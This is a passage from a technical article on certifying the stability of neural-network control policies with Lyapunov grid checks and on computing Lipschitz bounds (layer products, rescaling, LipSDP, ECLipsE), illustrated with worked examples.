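Scaling v up increases the margin but does not allow a larger radius, because L_Δv grows by the same factor. In the first example, 100v has a margin of 5 and an L_Δv of 2,620, which still allows a radius of 0.0019.

We can say something stronger. In one step v can fall by at most L_v times the distance that the state moves. The allowance is L_v (1 + C)τ, where C is the bound on the closed loop, either L_f (L_π + 1) or its split version. L_v cancels, and what remains is a condition on the system alone:

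τ < (distance moved in one step) / (1 + C).

For L_π = 10, the grid radius has to be less than 1/13 of the shortest step without the split, and less than about a third of it with the split. This limit holds for every Lyapunov function as long as the check combines global constants. The limit also explains the effect of the time step, since a system sampled ten times as often moves about a tenth as far in each step.

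The shape of v determines how close the check comes to this limit. In the example with next state (1 − ε)x, v = |x| reaches the limit exactly. The equally valid choice v = x² needs a grid of 20,000 points instead of 1,990, because its constant on the interval is 2, due to the slope at the ends, while its margin at x = 0.1 is only 0.000199. The steepness at the edge of the region determines the allowance, which the small margin near the goal, where v is shallow, has to cover.

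### The region around the goal

At the goal the system does not move, so the limit on τ is zero. Every grid therefore has a point near the goal that fails. By the definition of τ, some grid point lies within τ of the goal. At that point v is at most L_v τ and cannot fall by more than its own value, so the margin is at most L_v τ. The allowance L_v (1 + C)τ is at least as large, so the point fails. By the same argument, every grid point within (1 + C)τ of the goal fails, however good the policy is. In the first example that distance is 13.1 × 0.0019 = 0.025.

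The real gap around the goal is usually wider. Suppose that v = 2(|x₁| + |x₂|) and the policy lowers v by 5 percent per step. The margin is then at least 0.05 only at states with v ≥ 1, which are at least 0.5 from the goal in the 1-norm, and a grid designed for a margin of 0.05 certifies nothing closer. Because the margin shrinks to zero at the goal, no finite grid closes the gap, and halving it means halving the grid radius, which takes four times as many points in two dimensions and 64 times as many in six.

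Bobiti and Lazar cover the hole with a second Lyapunov function. They linearise the dynamics at the goal, solve the matrix equation for a quadratic function, and look for a level set small enough that the nonlinear terms don't stop this function from decreasing. The grid check then only has to cover the states outside this set. The main Lyapunov function keeps decreasing at those states, so the system must eventually enter the set, where the quadratic function shows that the system converges to the goal.

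Their first example has the next state

(½x₁ + x₁² − x₂², −½x₂ + x₁²).

The linear part halves the distance to the goal in each step, and the quadratic function is 1.33 (x₁² + x₂²). Bobiti and Lazar confirm with *fmincon*, a local numerical optimiser, that this function decreases from one step to the next in the box that extends 0.1 either way from the goal, and take the disc of radius 0.1 as their small set. A local search can miss violations, so this check is not a proof, but a short calculation gives one. At distance r from the goal (in the 2-norm), the quadratic terms have length at most 1.42r², so the next state is at most (0.5 + 1.42r)r from the goal. For r = 0.1 that is 0.064, and the distance, and so the function, shrinks for every r below 0.35.

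The disc could thus have been three times as wide, which would have removed the part of the grid that takes the most computation. Work on the local argument saves much more work on the grid by reducing the number of points, but a local argument is not always available. For a model of an engine's air and fuel control, the optimiser did not confirm any local Lyapunov function, so Bobiti and Lazar ran it on each cell that had failed the grid check. The certificate for the engine model therefore relies partly on a numerical search.

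### Refining only where the check fails

A uniform grid has to be fine enough for the worst point in the region. Since the margin varies so much, most of the grid's points are closer together than necessary. Berkenkamp and colleagues acknowledge that their check scales poorly with dimension, and suggest an adaptive grid for larger systems, citing *A sampling approach to finding Lyapunov functions for nonlinear discrete-time systems*, a conference paper also by Bobiti and Lazar.

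The 2016 method of Bobiti and Lazar starts with one cell that covers the whole region. If the cell's centre passes the test with the allowance for that cell, the cell is finished. Otherwise the method halves the cell along each axis and tests the centres of the new cells, repeating this until each cell passes or reaches a minimum size. Wherever v strictly falls, cells pass once they are small enough, because the allowance goes to zero with the size of the cell while the margin does not.

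In the example with next state (1 − ε)x, a cell centered at x may have a half-width of up to ε|x|/(2 − ε), so cells can be wider farther from the goal. The widest allowed cell stretches from a to a/(1 − ε), which is the distance the system covers in one step from the cell's outer end. For ε = 0.01, about 460 such cells cover the interval outside a hole of radius 0.1, compared with 1,990 on the uniform grid. With a hole of radius 0.01, the uniform grid needs 19,900 points and the adaptive one about 920.

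For the two-variable system above, Bobiti and Lazar checked 2,012 points with M = 4 and a minimum half-width of 0.02. An earlier version of their method used 3,191 points because it worked with overlapping squares instead of rectangles that fit the region. The cells became small around the goal and along the outer edge of the certified set. Most of the failed points beyond that edge belong to trajectories that settle at a different equilibrium, so the margin has to pass through zero on the way there, and no refinement will certify those points.

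Badings and colleagues' verifier for random systems avoids much of the wasted work of splitting such cells down to the minimum size. If the decrease condition fails at the grid point even without the allowance, the verifier stops refining and returns the point to the learner as a counterexample. If only the stricter test with the allowance fails, it divides the margin by the Lipschitz constant to estimate the cell size that would pass, and splits the cell no finer than that in one step. It never retests cells that have passed.

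Refinement lowers the number of points, but the number still grows with dimension. Halving a cell along every axis gives 4 cells in two dimensions and 64 in six, and the small cells along the edge of the region cover a surface with d − 1 dimensions. Bobiti and Lazar note that the number of samples is exponential in the dimension, although each sample can be tested on its own processor. With refinement, the split constant and a fast graphics card, Badings and colleagues verified their systems with two state variables in one to three minutes on average, including training the certificate. With three variables, the average was five to nine minutes. With four, they allowed up to 90 minutes and succeeded in five of ten runs.

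## Layer-product bounds and why they are loose

The grid sizes in the previous section all depend on a bound on L_π. For a neural network policy, the user has to compute that bound from the weights. The usual method is to multiply the Lipschitz bounds of the layers, as Berkenkamp and colleagues do for their pendulum policy. When v is also a network, the same method bounds L_v.

### One number per layer

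A layer multiplies its input by a weight matrix A, adds a constant vector (the bias) and applies an activation function such as ReLU to each entry. Adding the bias doesn't change the difference between two vectors, and ReLU and tanh never increase it because their slopes are between 0 and 1. A layer with either activation therefore multiplies the distance between two inputs by at most the matrix norm ‖A‖, which is the largest column sum of absolute entries in the 1-norm and the largest singular value in the 2-norm.

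Luo and colleagues give the rule that joins the layers. If g acts on the output of f, the combination has a Lipschitz constant of at most L_g L_f, because f stretches a step by at most L_f and g stretches the result by at most L_g. A network with n weight matrices therefore satisfies

L ≤ ‖A_n‖ × … × ‖A_2‖ × ‖A_1‖.

*Efficient and Accurate Estimation of Lipschitz Constants for Deep Neural Networks* (Fazlyab, Robey and colleagues, 2019) credits this layer-product bound to *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy and colleagues, 2014), which already called it conservative. *The multiplicative Lipschitz bound as an inductive bias* (Kuang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) calls it the trivial bound.

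The example network has A1 = [[4, −1], [−1, 1]] and A2 = [1, 2]. The largest absolute column sums are 5 for A1 and 2 for A2, so the bound in the 1-norm is 5 × 2 = 10. In the 2-norm it is 4.30 × 2.24 = 9.62. The true constants are 4 and 4.12, so both bounds are more than twice the true values. On the grids of the previous section, overestimating L_π by this much multiplied the number of points by up to 67.

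The product is too large because the worst cases of the two layers cannot happen together. A1 stretches a step most when only x₁ changes. A change of 1 in x₁ moves the first neuron's weighted sum by 4 and the second's by −1, a total of 5 in absolute value. A2 doubles a step only if the whole step is in the second neuron. Multiplying the two layers' constants therefore doubles all five units, although four of them reach the output through the first neuron.

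### The exact constant is out of reach

Listing the on-off patterns gave the true constants of the example network, but larger networks have too many patterns to list. The networks of Badings and colleagues have three hidden layers of 128 neurons, which allows up to 2³⁸⁴ patterns, or about 4 × 10¹¹⁵. Kuang and colleagues cite Virmaux and Scaman (2018), *Lipschitz Regularity of Deep Neural Networks*, for the result that no efficient algorithm can compute the true constant for networks in general.

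Exact methods exist, but their running time can grow exponentially with the number of neurons. *Exactly Computing the Local Lipschitz Constant of ReLU Networks* (Jordan and Dimakis, 2020) uses mixed-integer linear programming, a form of linear optimisation in which some variables must be whole numbers. These variables can represent whether each neuron is on or off. A solver can rule out many on/off patterns at once, but in the worst case the number it must check doubles with each added neuron.

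Virmaux and Scaman also propose their own method, which Fazlyab and colleagues describe as intractable even for small networks. Virmaux and Scaman therefore use a greedy search instead, but its result may be below the true constant, so a certificate cannot use it.

### Where the looseness comes from

Kuang and colleagues prove that in the 2-norm the product is exact for a single matrix with an activation function before it, and for almost every square matrix with one after it. In both cases some input puts all the neurons at their steepest point at once. The product can be loose once a second matrix follows the activation function, and they construct small networks to show how loose it can get.

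**Neurons that never switch on.** A ReLU neuron whose weighted sum is never positive always outputs 0. Take the chain y = ReLU(1000x), z = ReLU(−1000y). The layer-product bound is 1000 × 1000 = 10⁶, but y is never negative, so z is always 0 and the true Lipschitz constant is 0. In a variant, a neuron with an output weight of a million responds only while an earlier neuron's value lies in a certain band. The large weight contributes in full to the true constant if the earlier neuron's value can reach that band, and not at all otherwise. Whether it can reach the band can't be determined from the weight matrices alone.

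The layer product does not depend on the biases, which determine where each neuron switches on and so whether the slopes of different neurons add or cancel. Suppose a network has one input, 100 neurons that each compute ReLU(x + b) with their own bias b, and output weights that alternate between −1 and 1. The product is 100 whatever the biases are. If every bias is 1, the neurons cancel in pairs and the output is always 0. If the biases alternate between 1 and −1, the neurons with output weight −1 switch on at x = −1 and the others at x = 1, so the slope between those points is −50.

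Kuang and colleagues build similar pairs for tanh and sine activations. With sine, one choice of biases makes the product exact and another gives a constant function. The excess can be proportional to the number of neurons in a layer, and it multiplies across layers. They point out that semidefinite methods also ignore biases and so must allow for the worst choice.

The biases could not matter in the example network. It has as many inputs as hidden neurons and A1 is invertible, so all four on-off patterns occur whatever the biases are. The pendulum policy of Berkenkamp and colleagues, however, has two inputs and 32 neurons in its first layer. Each neuron switches between on and off at a line in the plane of states, and 32 lines divide a plane into at most 529 regions. So at most 529 of the layer's 4.3 billion possible patterns occur, and the biases help determine which.

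**Rescaling between layers.** For any positive λ, ReLU(λz) = λ ReLU(z), so we can multiply a neuron's incoming weights and bias by λ and divide its outgoing weights by λ without changing the function. With λ = 100 for the first neuron of the example network, A1 becomes [[400, −100], [−1, 1]] and A2 becomes [0.01, 2]. The outputs stay the same, but the bound in the 1-norm rises from 10 to 401 × 2 = 802. Kuang and colleagues prove that every ReLU network has an equivalent version with an arbitrarily large bound. Unlike the other two problems, this one is easy to fix. Choosing λ = ½ instead lowers the bound to 3 × 2 = 6.

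### How loose the bound is on real networks

Kuang and colleagues report that the layer-product bound has exceeded tighter bounds by factors from 10² to more than 10²⁰. The lower figure comes from work on classifiers by Zhang and colleagues (2018), *Efficient neural network robustness certification with general activation functions*. The higher one comes from Fazlyab and colleagues, who tested 100-layer networks with random, normally distributed weights.

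Such networks are very different from a typical policy. A factor of 10²⁰ over 100 layers is about 1.6 per layer, and at that rate the bound for a network with three weight matrices would be about four times too large. Training also changes the weights, which can loosen or tighten the bound. The range is a good reason to distrust the product for deep networks, but it gives little idea of the error for a policy with two or three hidden layers.

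### Weighted norms

In the 1-norm, Badings and colleagues find the best rescaling directly, without a search. Their algorithm gives each neuron a weight that measures how strongly it can affect the output. It starts at the output and works backwards. For the example network:

1. The output gets weight 1. The first hidden neuron can change it by 1 per unit and the second by 2. The larger number, 2, is the constant of this layer. Dividing both by 2 gives the hidden neurons the weights ½ and 1.
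2. A unit change in x₁ moves the first hidden neuron by 4 and the second by 1, which counts as ½ × 4 + 1 × 1 = 3. A unit change in x₂ moves each by 1, which counts as ½ × 1 + 1 × 1 = 1.5. The constant of this layer is 3, and the inputs get the weights 1 and ½.
3. The bound is 3 × 2 = 6.

The proof is the same as for the plain product. ReLU acts on each neuron separately, so it never increases the weighted 1-norm of a step, whatever the weights, and the layer constants multiply. No input weight exceeds 1, so a step's weighted 1-norm is at most its ordinary 1-norm, and 6 also bounds the Lipschitz constant in the ordinary 1-norm.

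The algorithm can also be read as a sum over paths. From x₁, one path to the output has weight 4 × 1 and the other has weight −1 × 2, so their absolute values add up to 6. For x₂, the sum is 1 + 2 = 3. The algorithm returns the largest such sum, for networks of any depth, and takes about as much work as evaluating the network once. Rescaling a neuron doesn't change the weight of any path, so the algorithm also returns 6 for the version of the network with λ = 100. Badings and colleagues prove that no other choice of weights gives a smaller product.

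The input weights also give a separate bound for each state variable with no extra computation. The output changes by at most 6 per unit of x₁ and at most 3 per unit of x₂.

### Averaged activations

The path sums still ignore signs. An increase in x₁ raises the output through the first neuron and lowers it through the second, and the algorithm adds the two effects. Badings and colleagues correct for part of this with a formula they extend from Combettes and Pesquet (2019). It uses the identity ReLU(z) = ½z + ½|z|. If we substitute this in the example network, we get

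y = ½ A2 A1 x + ½ A2 |A1 x|.

The first term is linear, so we can multiply the matrices before taking the norm, which preserves the signs of their entries. A2 A1 is [2, 1], which has norm 2. For the second term, the product of the norms, 10, still applies because taking absolute values never increases the distance between two points. The bound is the average, ½ (2 + 10) = 6.

With the weighted norms, the second term falls to 6 and the first stays at 2, so the bound is ½ (2 + 6) = 4, the true constant. The same repairs work in the 2-norm, where the best rescaling multiplies the first neuron's incoming weights by about 0.41.

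| Bound for the example network | 1-norm | 2-norm |
|---|---|---|
| Plain product | 10 | 9.62 |
| Best rescaling | 6 | 6.71 |
| Averaged activations | 6 | 5.93 |
| Both | 4 | 4.47 |
| True constant | 4 | 4.12 |

The paths from x₁ have a net weight of 2 and a total absolute weight of 6. Half the sum of these is 4, the weight of the positive path alone. With one hidden layer and one output, this calculation always gives the positive or negative total, whichever is larger in magnitude. That is the steepest slope any on-off pattern could produce for that input, because the worst pattern switches on all the neurons whose paths have one sign and switches off the rest. This pattern occurs in the example network, so the bound is exact in the 1-norm.

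In the network with 100 alternating neurons, the same calculation gives a bound of 50 whatever the biases are. The true constant is 50 if the biases alternate but 0 if they are all equal. The formula doesn't help with the dead neuron either, where both terms are 10⁶. After both repairs, the remaining looseness in a network with one hidden layer and one output comes from activation patterns that never occur.

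Each further layer doubles the number of terms, because each activation function has a linear half and an absolute-value half. For three weight matrices the bound is

¼ (‖A3 A2 A1‖ + ‖A3‖ ‖A2 A1‖ + ‖A3 A2‖ ‖A1‖ + ‖A3‖ ‖A2‖ ‖A1‖).

The last term is the plain product, and no other term exceeds it, so the average is never larger than the plain product. Because the average includes that term, it can improve on the plain product by at most a factor of four for a policy with two hidden layers. The formula holds for any activation function with slopes between 0 and 1, including tanh. It has eight terms for three hidden layers and would have about 10³⁰ for 100, which is why Fazlyab and colleagues consider it unsuitable for deep networks. The policies in this field are shallow enough that the number of terms is not a problem.

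Badings and colleagues compared their combined method with LipBaB, a program that narrows down the exact constant by splitting the problem into cases and can return an upper bound at any time. On the policies and certificates in their experiments, their method took 0.2 seconds, or 0.0002 seconds once the code had been compiled. LipBaB produced its first bound after 0.5 seconds, and that bound was on average 40 percent larger. It usually needed more than 100 seconds to find a better one. A typical run has 3 to 10 rounds of verification at about 20 seconds each, and the networks change between rounds, so they conclude that the better constant may not be worth the extra time.

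### How much of the gap needs heavy machinery

Kuang and colleagues tested rescaling on a network that classifies MNIST handwritten digits. It has 784 inputs (one per pixel), two hidden layers of 100 ReLU neurons and 10 outputs, and was trained to at least 97 percent test accuracy. The plain product in the 2-norm is 26.78. They then used a standard optimiser to find the scaling of the 200 hidden neurons that minimises the product, which took 31 seconds and gave 21.94. This bound is valid even if the optimiser stops too early, because rescaling never changes the function the network computes. ECLipsE, a semidefinite method that handles one layer at a time, gave 17.88 in 4 minutes and 46 seconds.

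Rescaling removed 4.84 of the 8.90 gap between the plain product and the semidefinite bound, a little more than half, in about a tenth of the time. The paper says the difference almost disappears in other settings, such as networks trained with an adaptive optimiser, but gives no numbers. It also does not report the network's true Lipschitz constant, so the semidefinite bound may itself be well above that constant.

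For a grid check, the ratio between Lipschitz bounds on the Lyapunov network matters more than the difference. The bound L_v multiplies the whole allowance for variation between grid points, so the number of grid points grows as L_v raised to the power of the number of state variables.

| Bound on L_v | Time to compute | Grid points, two variables | Grid points, six variables |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26.78, plain product | three matrix norms | 2.2 times as many | 11.3 times as many |
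| 21.94, after rescaling | 31 s | 1.5 times as many | 3.4 times as many |
| 17.88, semidefinite | 4 min 46 s | 1 | 1 |

If they were bounds on L_π, the effect would be smaller, because L_π appears in only one part of the allowance. In the earlier example with the split constant, L_Δv is 4.2 + 0.2 L_π. With six state variables, the plain product then needs 3.4 times as many points as the semidefinite bound, and the rescaled product needs 1.8 times as many.

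With two state variables, the quick repairs are enough. The check takes only a minute or two, so spending five minutes on a tighter constant gains little, especially if the learner changes the networks after each round. With six state variables, reducing the bound by even the last factor of 1.2 is worth a few minutes of computing. The MNIST comparison leaves out averaged activations, which helped about as much as rescaling on the example network, so quick methods might close more of the gap than that comparison shows.

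### Training against the bound

A user who trains the policy can also tighten the bound by changing the network. The bound is loose partly because some layers undo each other. If one layer multiplies x₁ by 10 and the next divides it by 10, the two together leave the input unchanged, but the product of their norms is 10. Kuang and colleagues prove that, for networks without activation functions that compute the identity, the smallest possible product of norms equals the true constant of 1. A larger network has more ways to compute nearly the same function, so penalizing the product during training can probably lower it without much loss of accuracy.

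Their training method adds the product, times a factor μ, to the loss. Every 200 steps they multiply μ by the ratio of the current product to the limit they want, so μ grows while the network is over the limit and shrinks while it is under. They tried ten limits between 10 and 100 on MNIST and compared the results with networks whose layers satisfy a semidefinite bound by construction. At the tightest limit, the training loss of an ordinary ReLU network with the penalty was 7.5 times that of Sandwich, one of the semidefinite designs. At the three loosest limits (60, 77 and 100), it was slightly lower than Sandwich's. All the networks reached between 98 and 99 percent test accuracy, so the differences in loss had little effect on classification. The effect of the plain product on training loss therefore depends on how tight the limit is, and a certificate usually needs a tight one.

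Kuang and colleagues got better results when they replaced ReLU with pairs of sine and cosine neurons. A sum such as w₁ sin(x + b₁) + w₂ sin(x + b₂) can be written as A cos x + B sin x, which turns the biases into weights. If two neurons cancel because of their biases, A and B are both zero and the product shrinks. This design had the lowest training loss at seven of the ten limits, and a residual design called CPL had the lowest at the other three, all of them tight. They tested it only on images. Badings and colleagues show that the general idea carries over to control, since they penalise large Lipschitz constants when pretraining the standard-layer policies for their main experiments.

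## Semidefinite-programming bounds

The repaired versions of the layer product still multiply matrix norms. LipSDP, a method by Fazlyab and colleagues, instead bounds the 2-norm Lipschitz constant of the whole network at once. It gives every neuron a weight and finds the weights by solving a semidefinite program. Such a program minimises a linear objective subject to a matrix M being positive semidefinite, meaning that zᵀMz is at least zero for every vector z.

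### One inequality per neuron

For a network with one hidden layer, let d = x − x′ be the difference between two inputs. The weighted sums of the hidden neurons differ by a = A1 d, because the biases cancel. If the neurons' outputs after the activation function differ by b, the network's outputs differ by A2 b.

An activation function with slopes between 0 and 1, such as ReLU or tanh, never reverses a change and never enlarges it. So bᵢ lies between 0 and aᵢ, whatever the sign of aᵢ, and

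bᵢ (aᵢ − bᵢ) ≥ 0

for every neuron i. LipSDP uses no other information about the activation function. Fazlyab and colleagues allow any range of slopes from α to β, which gives (bᵢ − αaᵢ)(βaᵢ − bᵢ) ≥ 0 and covers leaky ReLU, whose slope is small but positive on the negative side.

We want a number ρ such that ‖A2 b‖² ≤ ρ‖d‖² for every pair of inputs, because √ρ is then an upper bound on the Lipschitz constant. Choose a weight tᵢ ≥ 0 for each neuron, multiply its inequality by 2tᵢ and add them all up. The sum is at least zero for any pair of inputs. It is therefore enough to find ρ and weights with

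ρ‖d‖² − ‖A2 b‖² ≥ 2 Σ tᵢ bᵢ (aᵢ − bᵢ) for all vectors d and b.

The condition covers every b, including those that no pair of inputs produces. This makes it stronger than necessary, and Kuang and colleagues call the step lossy. In return, the side conditions on b disappear. What remains is a quadratic expression in d and b that must never be negative, which is the same as asking that the matrix

[ρI, −A1ᵀT ; −T A1, 2T − A2ᵀA2]

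is positive semidefinite. Here T is the diagonal matrix of the weights, I is the identity matrix and the semicolon separates the two rows of blocks. Both ρ and the weights enter the matrix linearly, so finding the smallest ρ is a semidefinite program, and a solver can find its global minimum.

### The bound on the example network

The example network has A1 = [[4, −1], [−1, 1]] and A2 = [1, 2]. With weights 1 and 6.75, the matrix is

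| | d₁ | d₂ | b₁ | b₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| d₁ | ρ | 0 | −4 | 6.75 |
| d₂ | 0 | ρ | 1 | −6.75 |
| b₁ | −4 | 1 | 1 | −2 |
| b₂ | 6.75 | −6.75 | −2 | 9.5 |

To find the smallest ρ by hand, fix d and insert the b that makes the expression smallest. This leaves ρ‖d‖² − dᵀSd, where

S = A1ᵀT (2T − A2ᵀA2)⁻¹ T A1 = [[16.284, −2.920], [−2.920, 5.102]].

The expression is never negative if ρ is at least 17.0009, the largest eigenvalue of S. With ρ = 17.001 the bound is 4.1232, and the true constant is √17 ≈ 4.1231. The best bound from rescaling and averaged activations was 4.47.

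Suboptimal weights can loosen the bound or give none, but they can't give one that is too low. Weights 1 and 6.8 give exactly ρ = 17, while weights 1 and 10 give ρ = 18.64, which is a bound of 4.32. Weights 1 and 3 give no bound, because 2T − A2ᵀA2 is no longer positive semidefinite and some b makes the expression negative for every ρ.

### More layers, fewer weights

For a deeper network, Fazlyab and colleagues write the same inequality for every neuron in every hidden layer, with the output differences of one layer as the input differences of the next. They describe three variants that differ in the form of T:

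- LipSDP-Neuron has one weight per neuron, as above.
- LipSDP-Layer has one weight per layer, which all of that layer's neurons share.
- LipSDP-Network adds a weight for every pair of neurons, so that their number grows with the square of the number of neurons.

On the example network, the best shared weight is about 2.98 and gives a bound of 5.68, much better than the plain product of 9.62. But LipSDP-Layer cannot give the two neurons the very different weights they need. Like the plain product, the LipSDP-Layer bound also has the weakness that it can change if we rescale a ReLU neuron's incoming and outgoing weights without changing the function. The LipSDP-Neuron bound does not change, because the weight tᵢ can compensate for the scaling factor.

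### The error in the network variant

Fazlyab and colleagues present LipSDP-Network as the most accurate of the three LipSDP variants, but it does not always give an upper bound on the Lipschitz constant. Pauli, Koch and colleagues published a counterexample in *Training robust neural networks using Lipschitz bounds* (2021). Xue, Lindemann and colleagues report the counterexample in a footnote to *Chordal Sparsity for Lipschitz Constant Estimation of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) and note that the original claim of an upper bound has since been amended. Some copies of the LipSDP paper still contain that claim, so a reader can easily pick the wrong variant.

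The idea behind the extra weights is that all neurons apply the same activation function. At a single input, the difference between two neurons' outputs therefore lies between 0 and the difference between their weighted sums. This is true, but LipSDP compares two inputs, so it needs the same statement about changes:

(b₁ − b₂) ((a₁ − a₂) − (b₁ − b₂)) ≥ 0.

Suppose the first neuron's weighted sum rises by 2 and stays negative, while the second's rises by 1 and is positive throughout. The input changes are then a = (2, 1) and the output changes are b = (0, 1), so the left side is −1 × (1 + 1) = −2. The two neurons apply the same function but start at different points on it, so they can respond differently to a change. The published proof shifts the activation function to each neuron's starting point and then applies a lemma that requires all the shifted functions to be the same, but they can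 differ when the starting points do.

The policy with the spike shows what this does to a certificate. On the interval from −1 to 1, four ReLU neurons produce it:

π(x) = 0.8 − 0.8 ReLU(x + 1) + 30.6 ReLU(x − 0.50) − 61.2 ReLU(x − 0.51) + 30.6 ReLU(x − 0.52).

All four weighted sums have slope 1, so the pair inequalities force the four output changes to be equal. The spike's three output weights sum to zero, so the spike disappears from the calculation. With large enough pair weights, LipSDP-Network gives a bound arbitrarily close to 0.8, although the true constant is 31.4. In the earlier grid check, an L_π of 0.8 wrongly certified the whole interval for this policy. LipSDP-Neuron gives 62 for the same network. That bound is loose and the grid check fails with it, but it doesn't produce a false certificate.

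The error is hard to notice in tests. On the example network, the pair inequality happens to hold for the worst pair of inputs, and LipSDP-Network returns the correct √17. Fazlyab and colleagues reported that its bounds nearly matched a simple lower bound, which looked like evidence of accuracy.

Xue and colleagues use a parameter τ (unrelated to the grid radius) to limit how far apart two paired neurons may be in the ordering of all neurons. In their experiments, the Lipschitz estimate fell by at least a factor of ten as τ rose. They note in a footnote that only τ = 0 (LipSDP-Neuron) certifies the Lipschitz constant in general, so a certificate cannot use the lower estimates.

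### Faster versions

Fazlyab and colleagues timed their method on a nine-core processor. For one hidden layer of 500 neurons, LipSDP-Neuron took 5.2 seconds and LipSDP-Layer took 2.9 seconds. For 3,000 neurons, they took about 12 and 8 minutes, respectively. A policy with two hidden layers of 32 neurons each has 64 neurons, so even the slower variant should take seconds at most.

LipSDP can be applied to deep networks by splitting them into blocks of a few layers, bounding each block and multiplying the results. The product is a valid upper bound, though usually looser than one computed for the whole network at once. On a network with 500 hidden layers of 100 neurons each, split into blocks of five layers, LipSDP-Neuron took 12 minutes and LipSDP-Layer just under four.

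Most entries of the matrix are zero because each layer interacts only with the layers next to it. Later work by Xue and colleagues uses this pattern, known as chordal sparsity, to replace the one large condition with an equivalent set of smaller ones. Their Chordal-LipSDP therefore returns the same bound as LipSDP. In tests on 50 random networks with 5 to 50 layers and 10 to 50 neurons per layer, it was much faster than LipSDP above about 20 layers. Below about 10 layers it was not necessarily faster, probably because setting up many small conditions also takes time.

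*ECLipsE* (Xu and Sivaranjani, 2024) splits the LipSDP-Neuron condition exactly into one condition per layer. It then chooses the multipliers layer by layer from the input to the output, looking ahead only to the next weight matrix. This can miss the best combination, so the bound may be slightly worse than that of LipSDP-Neuron. With one hidden layer there is only one set of multipliers to choose, so the two bounds are equal.

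The ECLipsE paper also gives a formula, ECLipsE-Fast, that sets one weight per layer without a solver. For n hidden layers of m neurons, the paper estimates that computation grows as n⁴m⁴ for LipSDP, nm⁴ for ECLipsE and nm³ for ECLipsE-Fast. On random networks with 80 neurons per layer and a limit of 15 minutes, LipSDP-Neuron failed at 30 layers and LipSDP-Layer at 50, while ECLipsE and ECLipsE-Fast both handled 100 layers. On wider networks with 50 layers, ECLipsE exceeded a 30-minute limit once each layer had 300 neurons, whereas ECLipsE-Fast took 15.6 seconds with 1,000 neurons per layer.

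*Improved Scalable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (Syed and Hu, 2025) shows that ECLipsE-Fast is one of many formulas of this kind. The paper's ECLipsE-GC formula sets the weight of each first-layer neuron to a factor between 0 and 2, divided by the sum of the absolute entries in that neuron's row of A1 A1ᵀ. For the example network, the rows are (17, −5) and (−5, 2), so the weights are the factor divided by 22 and by 7. (These weights equal tᵢ/ρ, so they are on a different scale from the ones above.) A factor of 1 gives a bound of 5.18 and a factor of 1.65 gives 4.36. Every factor in the range gives a valid bound, so the user can try many and keep the lowest result.

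| Bound for the example network, 2-norm | Weights | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Plain product | none | 9.62 |
| ECLipsE-Fast | one per layer, by formula | 6.94 |
| LipSDP-Layer | one per layer, by solver | 5.68 |
| ECLipsE-GC, factor 1.65 | one per neuron, by formula | 4.36 |
| LipSDP-Neuron and ECLipsE | one per neuron, by solver | 4.12 |
| True constant | | 4.12 |

The differences are smaller on trained networks. On four classifiers of handwritten digits with 100 to 400 neurons per layer, the best of Syed and Hu's formulas improved on ECLipsE-Fast by 3 to 8 percent, though the best formula varied by network. ECLipsE-GC was the best on all their deep random networks but worse than ECLipsE-Fast on three of the four classifiers. They did not run LipSDP on the same networks, so the remaining gap to LipSDP is unknown.

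Pauli, Gramlich and Allgöwer (2024), in *Lipschitz constant estimation for general neural network architectures using control tools*, also work layer by layer and extend the method to convolutional, pooling and residual layers. A policy that acts on camera images would need such layers, but one that acts on a short list of state variables normally doesn't.

Most of this progress is in handling deeper networks. For two hidden layers, n³ is 8, so by Xu and Sivaranjani's estimate ECLipsE reduces computation by a factor of about eight, and the full program already takes only seconds. LipSDP-Neuron is therefore the natural choice for the policies in this field. The formulas are useful when a learner recomputes the bound after every few training steps.

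### Biases and the region of interest

The biases cancel in the first step of the derivation, so a LipSDP bound holds for every choice of biases. It also holds for every activation function with slopes between 0 and 1, so it cannot be lower than the largest Lipschitz constant among all these networks. Changing the biases during training leaves the bound valid, which is convenient, but the bound can be far too high for a particular network.

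In the spike policy, the neuron with output weight −61.2 switches on only after one of the two neurons with weight 30.6, and the steepest slope is −0.8 + 30.6 − 61.2 = −31.4. With other biases, the −61.2 neuron could be on while both neurons with weight 30.6 are off, and the slope would be −62. The LipSDP-Neuron bound must cover this case. For the network of 100 alternating neurons, LipSDP-Neuron gives a bound of 50 for every choice of biases, including the one that makes the output constant. For the chain of two neurons that always outputs 0, it gives a million. The last two bounds are no better than those from combining rescaling with averaged activations. For networks with one hidden layer, one input and one output, LipSDP-Neuron and this combination always give the same bound.

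LipSDP has to allow for the worst biases, which also weakens one piece of evidence for its accuracy. On classifiers with five hidden layers, Fazlyab and colleagues find that their bounds are close to the norm of the product of all the weight matrices, which they call the naive lower bound. They conclude that the bounds almost equal the true constants. But the norm of the product is what the network's constant would be if every activation had slope 1 at once. LipSDP's bound can never be lower than this norm, because LipSDP allows slope 1, but a ReLU network's true constant can be. In the chain that always outputs 0, the norm of the product is also a million. The comparison shows that no method that ignores the biases could do much better on those classifiers, but it doesn't show how far the true constants are below the bounds.

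The bound also doesn't depend on where the system operates. In the box around (1, 2), the example network's local constant is 2.24, but LipSDP returns 4.12. If a policy is steep only in states the system never visits, the whole grid still has to be fine enough for that steep part.

Kuang and colleagues mention that Biertümpfel and colleagues (2026) combine semidefinite programming with an exponential-time algorithm to reduce these problems. Exponential time may be acceptable for a policy with a few dozen neurons, but it gives up the main advantage of LipSDP, whose running time grows only polynomially with the network's size.

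### The grid test in the 2-norm

The theorem of Berkenkamp and colleagues uses the 1-norm and LipSDP gives a constant in the 2-norm, so a user has to convert one or the other. Converting the theorem takes only a small change to the proof. In the 2-norm, the distance between two state-action pairs is the square root of the sum of the squared distances between the states and between the actions. If the state changes by at most τ, the action changes by at most L_π τ and the pair by at most √(1 + L_π²) τ. The allowance is therefore L_Δv τ with

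L_Δv = L_v L_f √(1 + L_π²) + L_v.

All constants and the grid radius must now be in the 2-norm. In the one-dimensional system 1.2x + u, L_f rises from 1.2 to √(1.2² + 1²) = 1.56, because a combined change in state and action is shorter in the 2-norm than in the 1-norm. With L_π = 0.8, L_Δv is then 3.00, slightly below the 3.16 of the 1-norm. The model's uncertainty βσ, which bounds the prediction error in the 1-norm, needs no conversion because the 2-norm of an error is never larger than its 1-norm. The split form L_f,x + L_f,u L_π also holds in the 2-norm, so a user can take the lower of the two closed-loop bounds.

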